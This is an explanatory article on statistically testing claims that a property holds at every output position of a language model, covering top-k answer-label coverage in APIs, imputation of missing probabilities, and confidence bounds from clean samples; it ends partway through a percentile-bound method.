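# Testing claims that a property holds at every position of a language model's output

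## What a claim about every output position says

A large language model is a program that takes in text and assigns a probability to every possible next piece of text. It writes an answer by repeating this prediction, adding one piece each time. Researchers often make universal claims about these predictions, such as that a certain piece of text is always among the model's 20 most probable predictions, or that a simplified copy of the model always predicts nearly what the original does. A single exception refutes such a claim, but researchers usually support it with an average, or with a small sample in which they found no exception. Before anyone can test the claim, they have to know exactly what to measure and which texts the claim covers.

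### Tokens, logits and ranks

Language models work on tokens, which are words, parts of words, punctuation marks or single characters. A model's vocabulary is the complete list of tokens available to it, and is usually built by byte-pair encoding. Baptista, Stuart and Tran (2026) illustrate this method in *Large Language Models* with the string "abcababc". The most frequent adjacent pair, "ab", becomes a new token, "d", which shortens the string to "dcddc". The most frequent pair is then "dc", which becomes "e", leaving "ede". On English text from the internet, the same procedure expands a vocabulary of about a hundred characters to tens of thousands of tokens, and most common words end up as one token each.

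A position is one place in a text at which the model predicts the next token, together with all the text before it. At each position the model computes a score for every token in the vocabulary. These scores are the logits, and they can be positive or negative. The softmax function converts them into probabilities:

p(v) = exp(z(v)) / Σ exp(z(u))

Here z(v) is the logit of token v, and the sum runs over every token u in the vocabulary. The resulting probabilities form the next-token distribution.

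A token's rank at a given position is its place when the vocabulary is sorted from most to least probable, so the most probable token has rank 1. Sorting by logit gives the same order, because a larger logit always means a larger probability. Temperature, a setting that makes output more or less varied, divides all the logits by the same positive number, which changes the probabilities but not the ranks.

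The top-k set consists of the k most probable tokens at a position. The top-p set is the smallest set of most probable tokens whose probabilities add up to at least p. Sampling software excludes improbable tokens by drawing the next token only from one of these sets. A top-k set has the same size at every position, while a top-p set is smaller when the model is more confident, as Ji, Tutunov and colleagues explain in *Decoding as Optimisation on the Probability Simplex* (2026).

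### Peaked and flat distributions

Entropy measures how spread out a next-token distribution is:

H = −Σ p(v) ln p(v)

Entropy calculated with natural logarithms is measured in nats. It is zero when one token has all the probability and ln m when m tokens share it equally, so exp(H) is an effective number of options. *LP-SFT* (2026), a paper on fine-tuning, found that the entropies of real predictions on chat, code and mathematics data cluster at such values, with visible ridges near those for two, three, four, five and ten equal options.

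Take two distributions over a vocabulary of 1,000 tokens. In the peaked one, a single token has probability 0.97 and the other 999 share the remaining 0.03 equally. In the flat one, every token has probability 0.001. *The Statistical Signature of LLMs* (2026) gives the entropy of the peaked shape, with h for the probability of the favoured token and n for the number of tokens:

H = −[h ln h + (1 − h) ln((1 − h)/(n − 1))]

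For h = 0.97 and n = 1,000 this comes to 0.34 nats. The flat distribution has an entropy of ln 1,000, or 6.91 nats.

| | Peaked | Flat |
|---|---|---|
| Entropy | 0.34 nats | 6.91 nats |
| Effective number of options | 1.4 | 1,000 |
| Probability held by 50 top tokens | 97.1% | 5% |
| Probability held by 200 top tokens | 97.6% | 20% |
| Size of the top-p set for p = 0.9 | 1 | 900 |

Being in the top 50 therefore means very different things at the two positions. In the peaked case, every token except the most probable one has a probability of about 0.00003, yet 49 of them are in the top 50. In the flat case, 950 tokens are outside the top 50, although each is about 33 times as probable as those 49.

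Both shapes occur in practice. In *Beyond the 80/20 Rule*, Wang, Yu and colleagues (2025) had the open model Qwen3-8B answer competition mathematics problems and computed the entropy at more than a million positions. About half had an entropy below 0.01 nats, and a fifth were above 0.672. *Lost in Backpropagation* (2026) reports a non-negligible number of positions above 5 nats for Llama-3.1-8B on web text, which is at least as much entropy as a choice among about 150 equally likely options. Because positions differ so much, testers often divide them into strata, groups that they sample and report separately, such as the tenth of positions with the highest entropy.

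For claims that compare two models, the usual measure is the KL divergence between their distributions p and q at the same position:

KL(p‖q) = Σ p(v) ln(p(v)/q(v))

*Better Estimation of the Kullback–Leibler Divergence Between Language Models* (2025) gives the same formula for whole strings, counting a term as zero where p is zero. The total is never negative, and it is zero only when the distributions are equal. It depends on the order of the distributions, and is 6.57 nats from the peaked distribution to the flat one but 3.50 nats in the other direction. Two distributions with a small KL divergence can still rank a token very differently. If all of one token's probability in the flat distribution moves to the other 999 tokens, the divergence from the new distribution to the old one is only 0.001 nats, but that token drops from joint first place to last.

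### Four kinds of claim

People often confuse four claims that need different evidence: an average, a failure rate, a bound on a percentile, and a universal claim. One set of measurements can illustrate all four. In *The Truncation Blind Spot*, Garcés Arias, Heumann and colleagues (2026) took fiction, Wikipedia articles and news stories by human writers and looked up the rank that five open models gave to each token the writer had used.

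The mean rank was 75.5 for fiction, 50.5 for news and 155.0 for Wikipedia, so a claim that the mean rank is below 100 is true for fiction and news but false for Wikipedia. To refute a claim about a mean, a tester needs the mean, usually from a random sample large enough to rule out chance. One bad position is not enough, although a single token at rank 50,000 adds about 50 to the mean of 1,000 positions. The median ranks were all below 2, so the means are far above the rank of a typical token.

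A failure rate is the share of positions at which a property fails. At k = 50, Garcés Arias and colleagues found that 8.1% of the writers' tokens fell outside the top-k set. That result is compatible with a claim of "less than 10%" but refutes "less than 5%". To estimate a failure rate, the tester again needs a random sample, or at least one weighted to correct for how it was chosen. A collection of failures that someone searched for shows that failures exist, but can't be used to estimate how common they are.

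A bound on a percentile limits the value at a fixed share of positions. *Beyond Point Estimates* (2025) defines a quantile as the smallest value such that at least a given share of cases are at or below it. Between 90.1% and 93.5% of the writers' tokens had rank 50 or better, depending on the kind of text, so the 90th percentile of rank was at most 50 in all three kinds and the 95th percentile was above 50. Finding ranks above 50 at more than a tenth of positions would refute the bound on the 90th percentile, but the bound allows up to a tenth of positions to have ranks above 50, however high. Raising the percentile makes the bound stricter, and *Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning* (2025) describes a similar scale of strictness, from the typical case at 0.5 to the worst case at 1.

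A universal claim is a claim that a property holds at every position in a stated domain. The domain is the set of models, prompts, positions and settings the claim covers. One counterexample, a position in the domain where the property fails, makes the claim false, whether the tester found it by chance, on a hunch or through a deliberate search. For example, "A writer's next token is always in the model's top 50" is false because it fails about once in every twelve tokens in the measurements above. Rarer failures also make a universal claim false. A property that fails at one position in a thousand will fail, on average, once in every thousand-token answer.

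### The letter "c" and the top 200

A discussion on the forum LessWrong contains a simple universal claim. Long (2025), in *Shorter Tokens Are More Likely*, trained two GPT-2-style language models on web text, one with an ordinary tokenizer and one with a tokenizer that split off an initial "c", so that "cat" became "c" and "at". Long then drew 1,000 samples of 200 characters from each model and counted the first letters of the words. When sampling from the full distribution at temperature 1, both models produced about the same share of words starting with "c". With top-k sampling (k = 200) at temperature 0.8, the split raised that share from 4% to 10%.

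A commenter supposed that the special tokenizer made it very likely that "c" was always in the top 200 tokens. One reason to think so is that, at the start of a word, the token "c" collects the probability of every word beginning with that letter. But nobody in the thread tested this, and the counts of first letters cannot settle it because they are averages. They could rise in the same way if "c" were in the top 200 at all but a few word beginnings.

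Anyone testing the claim must first specify the model and its numerical precision, the source of the text and whether people or the model wrote it, which positions count, the value of k, and how to treat ties. The comment doesn't specify most of these.

It is unclear even which model the claim is about. Besides the web-text models, Long also trained small models on Shakespeare, and the comment answered a reader who had trained another Shakespeare model with a different training objective. Numerical precision matters because neighbouring tokens near the cutoff can have almost equal logits. In *The Geometry of Language Model Logits*, Narashiman, Venkatramanan and Seshadri (2026) found that sorted logits closely follow the line z(r) ≈ μ − α ln r, where r is the rank and α is about 1.4 to 1.7 in trained models. On that line, the logits at ranks 200 and 201 differ by less than 0.01, a gap that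 coarse rounding can erase or reverse. A position's margin is its distance from a changed verdict, here the logit gap between "c" and the 200th token.

The distributions a test covers depend on the source of its text. *Unified Data Selection for LLM Reasoning* (2026) examined two collections of mathematical reasoning and found that the entropy threshold for the flattest 0.5% of token distributions was only about 1.55 to 1.60, roughly equivalent to a choice among five equally likely options. A test on such text would rarely include a distribution as flat as the one in the table. Flat distributions are probably more common in poetry, which *Large language models and the entropy of English* (Scheibner, Smith and Bialek, 2025) found much harder to predict than web pages or Wikipedia.

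The claim also needs to specify which positions count. Directly after the "c" of "cat", the model should predict "at" or some other ending, so a second "c" is unlikely. The commenter presumably meant only positions where a word begins, and a tester who counts every position may refute a different claim. The amount of preceding text needs a limit too, because Scheibner and colleagues found that as the context grows, the next token becomes almost perfectly predictable at a growing share of positions. At those positions, a single token takes nearly all the probability, and the rank of "c" may depend on tiny differences between the probabilities of the other tokens.

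A claim for k = 50 implies the same claim for k = 200, but not the other way round. The choice of k can matter a good deal. In measurements by Garcés Arias and colleagues, the share of writers' tokens outside the top-k set fell from 18.1% at k = 10 to 5.6% at k = 100. A claim should also state the vocabulary size, since it is much harder for a token to rank in the top 200 out of 50,000 than out of 300.

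In the flat distribution, where all 1,000 tokens are equally probable, the size of the top-50 set depends on how ties are handled. Garcés Arias and colleagues give tied tokens the rank of the last one in the group, so every token has rank 1,000 and the set is empty. Ji and colleagues allow arbitrary choices among tokens tied at the cutoff of a top-p set; the same policy for top-k would leave exactly 50 tokens. The code of nanoGPT, a program that Long adapted, keeps all 1,000 because it discards only logits strictly below the k-th. The web page *Reference · Sampling* reproduces this code.

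Finally, the result depends on who wrote the text. If the model generated it with k = 200, every token came from a top-200 set, so "the next token is always in the top 200" is true by construction. The claim about "c" is not, but the sampling settings still determine which positions the tester sees. The top-200 claim can be false for text written by people. *LLMs Exhibit Significantly Lower Uncertainty in Creative Writing Than Professional Writers* (2026) notes that human continuations contain more tokens outside the top 20 than model continuations do.

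With all of these settled, the claim might be that the token "c" has rank 200 or better at every position that begins a new word and has at most 1,000 tokens before it, in a named collection of human-written web pages. The claim would cover Long's web-text model with the split "c", running in 32-bit arithmetic, and tied tokens would all take the worst rank in their group. One such position with "c" at rank 201 would refute it.

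## Are the answer tokens always in the list an API returns?

Many evaluations of language models depend on a claim like the one about "c". To score a model on multiple-choice questions, researchers often read its choice from the probabilities of the answer labels, such as "A" to "D", at the first position of its answer. Anyone who runs an open model can look up the probability of every label. Companies that offer a model through an API, an interface for requests from other programs, usually return only a short list of the most probable tokens. In 2025 OpenAI and DeepSeek returned at most 20, according to Toney-Wails and Wails (2025) in *Certain but not Probable?*

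The usual procedure is:

1. Send the question with its labelled options and an instruction to answer with a label.
2. Request one token of output, along with the log-probabilities (the natural logarithms of the probabilities) of the k most probable tokens.
3. Keep the tokens in the list that are valid labels and discard the rest.
4. Convert the log-probabilities to probabilities and divide each by their sum, so that the labels add up to 1.
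5. Take the most probable label as the model's answer, or use the whole distribution, for example to measure confidence.

Step 3 introduces the assumption. If "D" is not in the list, step 4 treats its probability as zero. The procedure is exact only if every valid label is among the top k tokens at every answer position, which is a universal claim.

A label can also seem to be missing when it is in the list under another spelling. Most tokenizers have separate tokens for "17" with and without a space before it. Ansari (2026) added the two together in *3, 7, 14, 17, 42*, a study of how models pick random numbers, and warned that scoring only one gives a plausible but wrong answer with no sign of the error.

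### What researchers have checked

*MORABLES* (Marcuzzo, Zangari and colleagues, 2025) presents a benchmark of 709 fables, each with five candidate morals. The paper states that GPT-4o's answer labels are "consistently among these top 20", but doesn't give the number of positions checked. The statement accompanies a test on 100 fables, with three runs each of GPT-4o and Llama 3.3 70B. Each run compared the accuracy of the generated token with the accuracy of the model's most probable label. These accuracies were 83.0% and 81.5% for GPT-4o, and 70.0% and 71.0% for Llama.

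We can't tell from these accuracies whether all five labels were in the list, because accuracy depends only on the most probable label. If the list contains any of the labels, it contains that one. The other four could be anywhere outside the top 20 without changing the score.

Karmakar and Chatterjee (2026) tested the assumption in *What Single-Prompt Accuracy Misses*, using a list ten times as long, the top 200 tokens. They ran five open models of 3 to 8 billion parameters on five benchmarks, with five prompt wordings and 500 questions per combination. The list included every valid label for 99.3% of examples on MNLI, which tests whether one sentence follows from another, 84.0% on the science questions of ARC-Challenge, and 78.6% on MMLU-Pro, which has ten options per question. So on MMLU-Pro, at least one answer letter was missing from the list at about 2,700 of 12,500 positions.

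On MMLU-Pro, all the failures occurred in 11 of the 25 combinations of model and wording, where nearly half the lists lacked a letter, on average. In the other 14, the list was complete for all 500 questions, so a tester who tried only one of those combinations would have seen no failures. One of the five wordings asked for step-by-step reasoning, so answers often began with a word such as "Let", which probably explains some of the missing letters.

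These results refute the general claim that answer labels are always in the top 20, or even the top 200. They don't refute the statement about GPT-4o, which is a different model answering different questions. However, Karmakar and Chatterjee found that the missing letters had negligible probability and barely affected their confidence scores.

An answer label can be missing from the list because the model gives it almost no probability. *Diversifying RLVR Rollouts via First-Token Exploration* (2026) reports that on school mathematics problems, the instruction-tuned model Gemma4-31B gave its most probable first token an average probability of 0.995 and its 20th most probable 0.000000322. A token missing from a list of the top 20 would be even less probable than the 20th.

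### What a missing token still tells us

Suppose that the probabilities in a list add up to 0.96, leaving 0.04 for all other tokens, and that the last token in the list has probability 0.002. "D" is missing. Its probability is at most 0.002, because a more probable token would have taken the last place. It is also at most 0.04, because all the missing tokens share that leftover. With s for the smallest returned probability and r for the leftover:

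0 ≤ p(D) ≤ min(s, r) = min(0.002, 0.04) = 0.002

When the distribution is very peaked, the leftover probability r can be a tighter limit than s. If r were 0.0005, "D" could have a probability of at most 0.0005. When K labels are missing, their combined probability is at most min(Ks, r), so with the original r, three missing labels have a combined probability of at most 0.006.

How much missing labels affect the results depends on which labels are in the list. If "A", "B" and "C" have probabilities of 0.50, 0.30 and 0.10, then "A" has 55.6% of the labels' total when "D" has zero and 55.4% when "D" has 0.002. But if words such as "The" fill most of the list, "A" might have only 0.003 and the other three labels might be missing, with at most 0.002 each. "A" is then still the most probable label, but its share of the total, and so the model's confidence in it, could be anything from 33% to 100%.

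Flat distributions are even harder. *A Formal Framework for Uncertainty Analysis of Text Generation* (2026) points out that a fixed top-k list captures an unknown share of the probability. In the flat distribution described earlier, each missing label would have a probability of only 0.001, the same as each label in the list.

### Filling in the missing labels

Researchers often impute the missing probabilities, or replace them with assumed values. *Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models* (2026), which used top-5 lists from GPT-4o, sets them to zero and acknowledges that the true values are higher. *VLM Judges Can Rank but Cannot Score* (2026), a study of models that rate on a scale from 1 to 5, assigns a probability of 0.00001 to any rating missing from Gemini 2.5 Flash's top 20.

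Other rules estimate a missing token's probability from the smallest one returned. Costa, Alves and Vicente (2025) used that smallest value for missing digits when models answered a moral questionnaire in the role of different people, in *Moral Susceptibility and Robustness under Persona Role-Play in Large Language Models*. *LLMs Exhibit Significantly Lower Uncertainty in Creative Writing Than Professional Writers*, which deals with the words of a text rather than answer labels, subtracts 2 nats from the smallest log-probability, which multiplies the probability by about 0.135. Even this lower estimate is usually too high for tokens far down the ranking, such as one at rank 1,000.

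A more elaborate rule comes from Jian, Mou and colleagues (2026), in *Representational Equality in Cross-country Value Simulation*, who used models to simulate survey answers from 2,420 population groups in 59 countries. They requested the top 20 tokens. With r for the leftover, K for the number of missing options and m for the smallest probability among the options in the list, each missing option gets:

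min(r/K, m)

They then rescale the probabilities of all the options to add up to 1. If the list contains no usable option, they give every option the same probability, so a position with no information about the options gives the same result as an evenly divided population.

As Jian and colleagues note, r/K does not bound an option's true probability. The rule can also assign an option more probability than it could have. In the example where only "D" is missing, r/K is 0.04 and m is 0.10, so "D" gets 0.04, 20 times its maximum. Replacing m with s, the smallest probability of any returned token, would prevent this.

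| Rule | Source | Probability given to "D" (true value at most 0.002) |
|---|---|---|
| Zero | *Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models* | 0 |
| Fixed value | *VLM Judges Can Rank but Cannot Score* | 0.00001 |
| Smallest returned, less 2 nats | *LLMs Exhibit Significantly Lower Uncertainty in Creative Writing Than Professional Writers* | 0.00027 |
| Smallest returned | Costa and colleagues | 0.002 |
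| Share of leftover, capped at m | Jian and colleagues | 0.04 |

A fixed value can also be too high. For a distribution as peaked as Gemma4-31B's, 0.00001 would be about 30 times the upper bound on a missing token's probability. A simple check is to run the analysis once with zeros and once with the upper bound. Costa and colleagues compared the two, and their aggregate scores hardly changed.

Entropy needs more care because it depends on every token, including those that aren't labels. Toney-Wails and Wails put the leftover probability into one extra token called "other", and note that this probably underestimates the entropy slightly. With a leftover of 0.04, the extra token contributes −0.04 ln 0.04, or 0.13 nats. Since no missing token can have a probability above 0.002, the missing tokens actually contribute at least −0.04 ln 0.002, or 0.25 nats.

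### Leaving out positions with low coverage

Another approach is to measure how much probability the list captures and exclude cases where it captures too little. Montero-Porras, Abels and Lenaerts (2026), in *Prompt framing governs LLM default following in collective-action settings*, had seven models choose a number from 0 to 30 in games about shared resources, and tested whether a pre-filled number changed the choice. Each list had only five tokens, so it could not contain all 31 answers. For each combination of model and prompt, they added up the probabilities of the valid answers in the list and called this total "coverage". They excluded combinations with coverage below 0.90 from analyses that need the full distribution, and did not impute missing values.

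This avoids inventing probabilities, and coverage is more informative than a count of missing labels. But the exclusions aren't random. Montero-Porras and colleagues acknowledge that models that spread their probability across many answers may fall below the threshold. If a model gave all 31 numbers the same probability, and each number were one token, the top five would cover only 16%. In the three-answer version of the games, a model that gave every answer the same probability could reach 100%. The threshold could therefore distort a comparison between the two versions.

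The bias is worst when the excluded cases are the ones that would refute the claim. For example, 100 answer positions might include 80 with peaked distributions and 20 with flat ones. If the list contains every label at the peaked positions but lacks one label at 10 of the flat positions, the failure rate is 10%. A coverage threshold that removes all 20 flat positions would reduce the measured rate to zero, and the assumption would appear to hold everywhere.

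Readers can't easily tell how much this affected the study of pre-filled numbers, because its tables use the same dash for failed requests and low coverage. The tables therefore don't show how many flat distributions were left out. For GPT-5.4 nano, a small model, one average in the resource-extraction game covers only two of the five pre-filled numbers that differed from the model's own preference, while most other models have all five.

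Coverage can also be low when the distribution is peaked, if the most probable token isn't an answer. Ansari used open models and computed the total probability of all valid numbers directly, without a truncated list. In its default mode, the reasoning model Qwen3-0.6B gave a probability of 0.99965 to a marker that opens its reasoning and about 6 × 10⁻¹⁵ to all valid numbers combined, because it hadn't begun its answer.

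### Does the first token reveal the answer?

Reading an answer from the first token also assumes that the most probable label is the answer the model goes on to write. This can fail even when every label is in the list, because a reply that begins with "A" might read "A possible answer could be C".

*My Answer is C* (Wang, Ma and colleagues, 2024) measured how often the label with the highest first-token probability differed from the option chosen in the full written answer, using six models from the Llama 2 and Mistral families. On opinion-survey questions, the two differed in up to 66.2% of cases for the smallest Llama 2 model, partly because it often refused to answer. On MMLU, a test of academic knowledge, the mismatch ranged from 9.0% to 51.4%. The model with the highest mismatch scored 41.0% when graded on its written answers but 34.9% when graded on its first tokens.

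Newer models can fail in the same way if the prompt doesn't suit the scoring method. When Karmakar and Chatterjee asked for step-by-step reasoning on ARC-Challenge but scored the first character, average accuracy fell from 79.6% to 14.2%. Searching the same replies for the final answer raised it to 75.5%. But Jian and colleagues found that first-token and written answers agreed closely in their survey simulations, so the assumption needs checking for each set-up.

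One remedy is prefilling, in which the researcher writes the start of the model's reply and the model continues it. Cappelletti, Poppi and colleagues (2025), in *Improving LLM First-Token Predictions in Multiple-Choice Question Answering via Output Prefilling*, used the words "Given the question and the possible options, my answer is:". This raised the share of MMLU questions on which Llama-3.1-8B's most probable token was a valid label from 9.5% to 99.3%. The model's accuracy on MMLU, measured the usual way by considering only the valid labels, rose from 63.1% to 68.4%. Across 14 benchmarks, the average gain in accuracy ranged from 1.8 to 25.9 percentage points, depending on the model.

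Prefilling worked less well for some models. Phi-4's share of valid top tokens on MMLU rose from 10.7% to only 41.2%, and Mistral-Nemo's share on a test of social reasoning fell from 56.5% to 53.9%. In Ansari's experiments, Mistral-7B-Instruct assigned all valid numbers a total probability below 0.0001 when the reply was prefilled with "Answer: ".

Even successful prefilling doesn't put every valid answer in the list. When Ansari asked the instruction-tuned gemma-3-4b for a random number from 1 to 30 and prefilled "Answer: ", the model gave 17 a probability of 1.000 to three decimal places. The other 29 numbers shared almost no probability, and a top-20 list can't include all of them.

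## What a sample without failures can show

In Karmakar and Chatterjee's measurements, 14 combinations of model and prompt wording gave a complete list of answer letters for all 500 MMLU-Pro questions. A tester who saw only one of those combinations could be almost certain that its failure rate is below 5%, because at that rate about 25 of the 500 positions should have failed. But the tester couldn't rule out a failure rate of 0.1%, at which a sample of 500 contains no failures about 61% of the time. A sample without failures therefore puts an upper limit on the failure rate, and that limit depends on the sample's size.

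### The rule of three

Let f be the failure rate in the domain, and suppose that a tester picks n positions independently and at random. The property holds at each of them with probability 1 − f, so the probability that it holds at all n is:

(1 − f)^n

The higher the failure rate, the smaller this probability. The 95% upper bound is the failure rate at which it has fallen to 0.05:

(1 − f)^n = 0.05

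f = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)

If the true failure rate were above this bound, fewer than 5% of such samples would be clean.

Taking natural logarithms of both sides gives n ln(1 − f) = ln 0.05 ≈ −3. For small f, ln(1 − f) is close to −f, so f ≈ 3/n, a simpler formula that statisticians call the rule of three. The value 3/n is always slightly higher than the exact bound.

| Clean positions | Exact 95% upper bound | 3/n |
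|---|---|---|
| 10 | 25.9% | 30% |
| 100 | 2.95% | 3% |
| 500 | 0.597% | 0.6% |
| 3,000 | 0.0998% | 0.1% |
| 1,000,000 | 0.0002996% | 0.0003% |

*What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (Kaur, 2026) applies the same formula to safety tests, in which evaluators try to make a model produce harmful output. If 0.1% of prompts lead to harmful output, a test with 520 prompts has a 59.4% chance of finding no failures, and a test with 2,100 prompts has a 12.2% chance. Getting that chance below 5% takes about 3,000 prompts, or about 30,000 if the harm rate is 0.01%. The largest of the eight public test suites that Kaur reviewed has 2,100 items.

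The bound applies only to the domain from which the tester drew the sample. The 500 complete lists give an upper bound of 0.6% for one combination of model and wording, but failures were far more common for some other combinations. Kaur points out that failures could occur only on inputs that a test almost never includes but that make up nearly all of a model's real use. A test that found no failures would then put no limit on the failure rate in real use.

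### From positions to whole answers

After 3,000 clean positions, the failure rate could still be 0.1%. An answer of 1,000 tokens has 1,000 positions, so if failures occur independently at that rate, the probability that the answer contains at least one is:

1 − 0.999^1000 = 0.632

About 63% of 1,000-token answers would contain a failure, even though the property holds at 99.9% of positions.

If failures cluster, they affect fewer answers. For example, if there is an average of one failure per answer but every affected answer has ten, only 10% of answers are affected.

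To estimate how many answers contain a failure, a tester can sample whole answers and count an answer as failed if the property fails anywhere in it. This avoids having to guess how failures cluster. In the formula, n is then the number of answers. If 299 independent answers contain no failures, the 95% upper bound on the share of answers with a failure is 1%. If each answer is 1,000 tokens long, the tester must check 299,000 positions.

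Published results sometimes mix counts of prompts with counts of responses. Kaur gives an example from Anthropic's model card for Claude 2 (2023). On 4 of 328 test prompts, Claude 2 gave a response that was rated more harmful than a fixed refusal. Anthropic had sampled five responses to each prompt, or 1,640 in all, and the card doesn't include the number of harmful responses. Readers can therefore estimate the share of prompts that sometimes produce a harmful response, but not the share of responses that are harmful.

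### When some positions fail

A tester who has found a failure may still want to know how common failures are. If x of n independent positions fail, the 95% Clopper-Pearson interval for the failure rate runs from L to U, where:

P(x or more failures, if f = L) = 0.025

P(x or fewer failures, if f = U) = 0.025

These probabilities come from the binomial distribution, in which the probability of exactly k failures is C(n, k) f^k (1 − f)^(n − k), and C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k positions out of n. The limits are also quantiles of beta distributions, which most statistics software can compute:

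L = the 0.025 quantile of Beta(x, n − x + 1)

U = the 0.975 quantile of Beta(x + 1, n − x)

For the 4 harmful cases in 328 prompts, the interval is 0.33% to 3.09%. One failure in 3,000 positions gives about 0.0008% to 0.19%.

With no failures, the lower limit is zero, so *Sound Probabilistic Safety Bounds for Large Language Models* (2026) uses a one-sided bound. Putting the whole 5% into the upper limit gives the formula behind the rule of three. Software that reserves 2.5% for each side gives a higher limit, about 3.7/n.

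The most common error bars don't work for clean samples. They rely on the central limit theorem, by which the average of a large sample is approximately normally distributed, and they use the standard error:

SE = √(p(1 − p)/n)

If a sample contains no failures, the estimated standard error is zero and the error bar has no width. Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025) point out in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* that this wrongly suggests certainty. In their simulations with 100 questions per test, nominal 95% intervals computed from the standard error contained the true value only 92.5% of the time.

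Bowyer and colleagues consider Clopper-Pearson intervals wider than necessary and prefer two alternatives. One is the Wilson score interval, an approximation that keeps a sensible width when every item passes. The other is a Bayesian interval, which starts from a prior, the probabilities assigned to the possible failure rates before the test. With a prior that treats all failure rates as equally likely, the 95% upper bound after n items without a failure is 1 − 0.05^(1/(n + 1)). This is almost the same as the exact bound above, so the choice between the Bayesian and exact bounds hardly matters when n is large.

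NIST, the US standards agency, drafted practices for automated benchmark evaluations and took comments on them until March 31, 2026. According to the trade publication Executive Gov, the draft recommends not generalizing results beyond their intended scope, and reporting either confidence intervals or standard errors. The two options aren't equivalent for a sample without failures, because a standard error of zero hides the uncertainty that a suitable interval would show.

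A failure can also support one claim while refuting another. Suppose a test with 520 prompts produces one harmful output, and an evaluator wants to know whether the harm rate is 1% or 0.5%. The evaluator should expect about five harmful outputs at 1% and two or three at 0.5%, so a single one is evidence for the lower rate, as Kaur's calculations show. That one output also refutes the claim that the model never produces harmful output.

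### Why a finite sample can't establish a universal claim

A sample without failures is always compatible with some failure rate above zero. If the rate were 1/(100n), a sample of n positions would contain no failures 99% of the time, so finding none would hardly help to distinguish that rate from zero. Checking ten times as many positions lowers the upper bound on the failure rate by a factor of ten, but never to zero.

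If the domain were infinite, even a failure rate of zero wouldn't show that a property holds at every position. Wagenmakers, Zabell and Gronau (2023), in *J. B. S. Haldane's Rule of Succession*, note that a property can hold in a share of cases that approaches 100% and still have infinitely many exceptions. For example, if a property fails only at positions 10, 100, 1,000 and so on without end, its failure rate approaches zero as the sequence grows.

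Limiting the length of the text makes the domain finite, but a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens still allows about 10^4,699 texts of 1,000 tokens. A named collection of web pages is much smaller, and a tester may be able to check every position in it. Checking only a random sample is a poor substitute, because the sample can easily miss a rare failure. If the collection has a million positions and the property fails at exactly one, a random sample of 3,000 different positions misses the failure 99.7% of the time. To have a 95% chance of finding it, the tester must check 950,000 positions.

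It therefore matters whether a claim covers a particular set of texts or all texts like them. In the NIST publication *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models*, Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues (2026) make this distinction for accuracy. Benchmark accuracy is a model's performance on the questions in a benchmark, and generalized accuracy is its performance on the wider population of similar questions. NIST's summary, *New Report*, explains that confidence intervals for generalized accuracy are wider because they account for the selection of the questions. Similarly, checking every position in a collection of web pages settles a claim about that collection, but the collection is only a sample for a claim about all web pages.

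### The probability that the claim is true

An upper bound on the failure rate is not the probability that a universal claim is true. To calculate that probability, a tester needs a prior. In the 18th century, the mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace started from the assumption that θ, the share of cases in which a property holds, is equally likely to have any value from 0 to 1. After n clean cases, the probability that the next N cases are all clean is then the average of θ^(n + N) divided by the average of θ^n:

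(1/(n + N + 1)) / (1/(n + 1)) = (n + 1)/(n + N + 1)

Laplace's rule of succession gives a probability of (n + 1)/(n + 2) that the next position is clean after n clean ones. After 3,000 clean positions, that probability is 99.97%. By the same reasoning, the probability is 75% that the next 1,000 are all clean, 50% for the next 3,001, and 0.3% for the next million.

By this calculation, the next 1,000-token answer has a 25% chance of containing a failure. The earlier figure of 63% is higher because it uses the upper bound on the failure rate, while Laplace's rule averages over all possible rates.

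Under Laplace's assumption, the probability that all N cases are clean goes to zero as N grows without limit, so a universal claim about an unlimited domain has zero probability however many clean cases a tester has seen. Wagenmakers and colleagues explain that the assumption rules the claim out from the start, because it spreads the probability over a continuous range and leaves none for the single value θ = 1.

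The mathematician Augustus De Morgan discussed this problem in 1847. After 100 clean cases, the odds are 1,000 to 101 against the next 1,000 all being clean. De Morgan acknowledged that this conflicts with how people think. His explanation was that people also have reasons, besides the count, to expect uniform laws. A tester may have such a reason too, for example when the sampling method guarantees the property.

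In the 20th century, the statistician Harold Jeffreys objected that Laplace's low probabilities did "not correspond to my state of belief or anybody else's". He proposed giving the universal claim some probability of its own before the test. According to *Harold Jeffreys's Theory of Probability Revisited* (2008), Jeffreys suggested that, for a finite population, part of the prior probability be reserved for the two extremes, in which every case has the property or none does.

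*From Hume to Jaynes* (2025) works through a version with an unlimited domain. It gives the universal claim a probability of one half, and spreads the other half evenly over all values of θ. If the claim is true, a clean sample has probability 1. If it is false, a clean sample has probability 1/(n + 1). The probability of the claim after n clean cases is therefore:

(1/2) / (1/2 + (1/2) × 1/(n + 1)) = (n + 1)/(n + 2)

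This is the same fraction as in Laplace's rule, but here it is the probability that the property always holds. After 3,000 clean positions, it is 99.97%. A tester who initially gives the claim a probability of only 0.1% ends up at 75%.

These high probabilities depend on what the tester expects if the claim is false. An even spread over θ gives an average failure rate of 50%, so the universal claim is compared mostly with failure rates that a few dozen positions would reveal. For claims about language models, the more plausible alternative is often that the property almost always holds. Wagenmakers and colleagues represent this alternative by the distribution Beta(α, 1), which has an average failure rate of 1/(α + 1). The Bayes factor is then n/α + 1. This is the probability of the clean sample under the universal claim divided by its probability under the alternative.

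The following table gives the results of 3,000 clean positions for a tester who starts with a probability of 50% for the universal claim.

| α | Average failure rate if the claim is false | Bayes factor | Probability of the claim after the test |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 3,001 | 99.97% |
| 100 | 1% | 31 | 96.9% |
| 1,000 | 0.1% | 4 | 80% |
| 1,000,000 | 0.0001% | 1.003 | 50.1% |

In the last row, the tester has learned almost nothing from the test about whether the claim is true. Jeffreys's prior allows a sample to support a universal claim, but the support is strong only if the tester has other reasons to think that any failures would be fairly common.

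### Bounding a high percentile

A tester can sometimes replace the universal claim with a bound on a high percentile, which a finite sample can support. For measurements such as rank or KL divergence, the sample can contain some bad values and still support the bound.

In 2024, uit de Bos and Garriga-Alonso, in *Adversarial Circuit Evaluation*, proved a formula for this purpose. They were studying circuits, which are parts of a neural network that researchers believe carry out a particular task. They measured the KL divergence between the predictions of the full model and those of the circuit, and wanted an upper bound on its 99th percentile. The method has four steps:

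1. Choose a percentile p, such as 0.99, and a slack ε, such as 0.005.
2. Measure the KL divergence on n independent inputs.
3. Sort the values from smallest to largest.
4. Use the value at place (p + ε)n, rounded up, as the upper bound.

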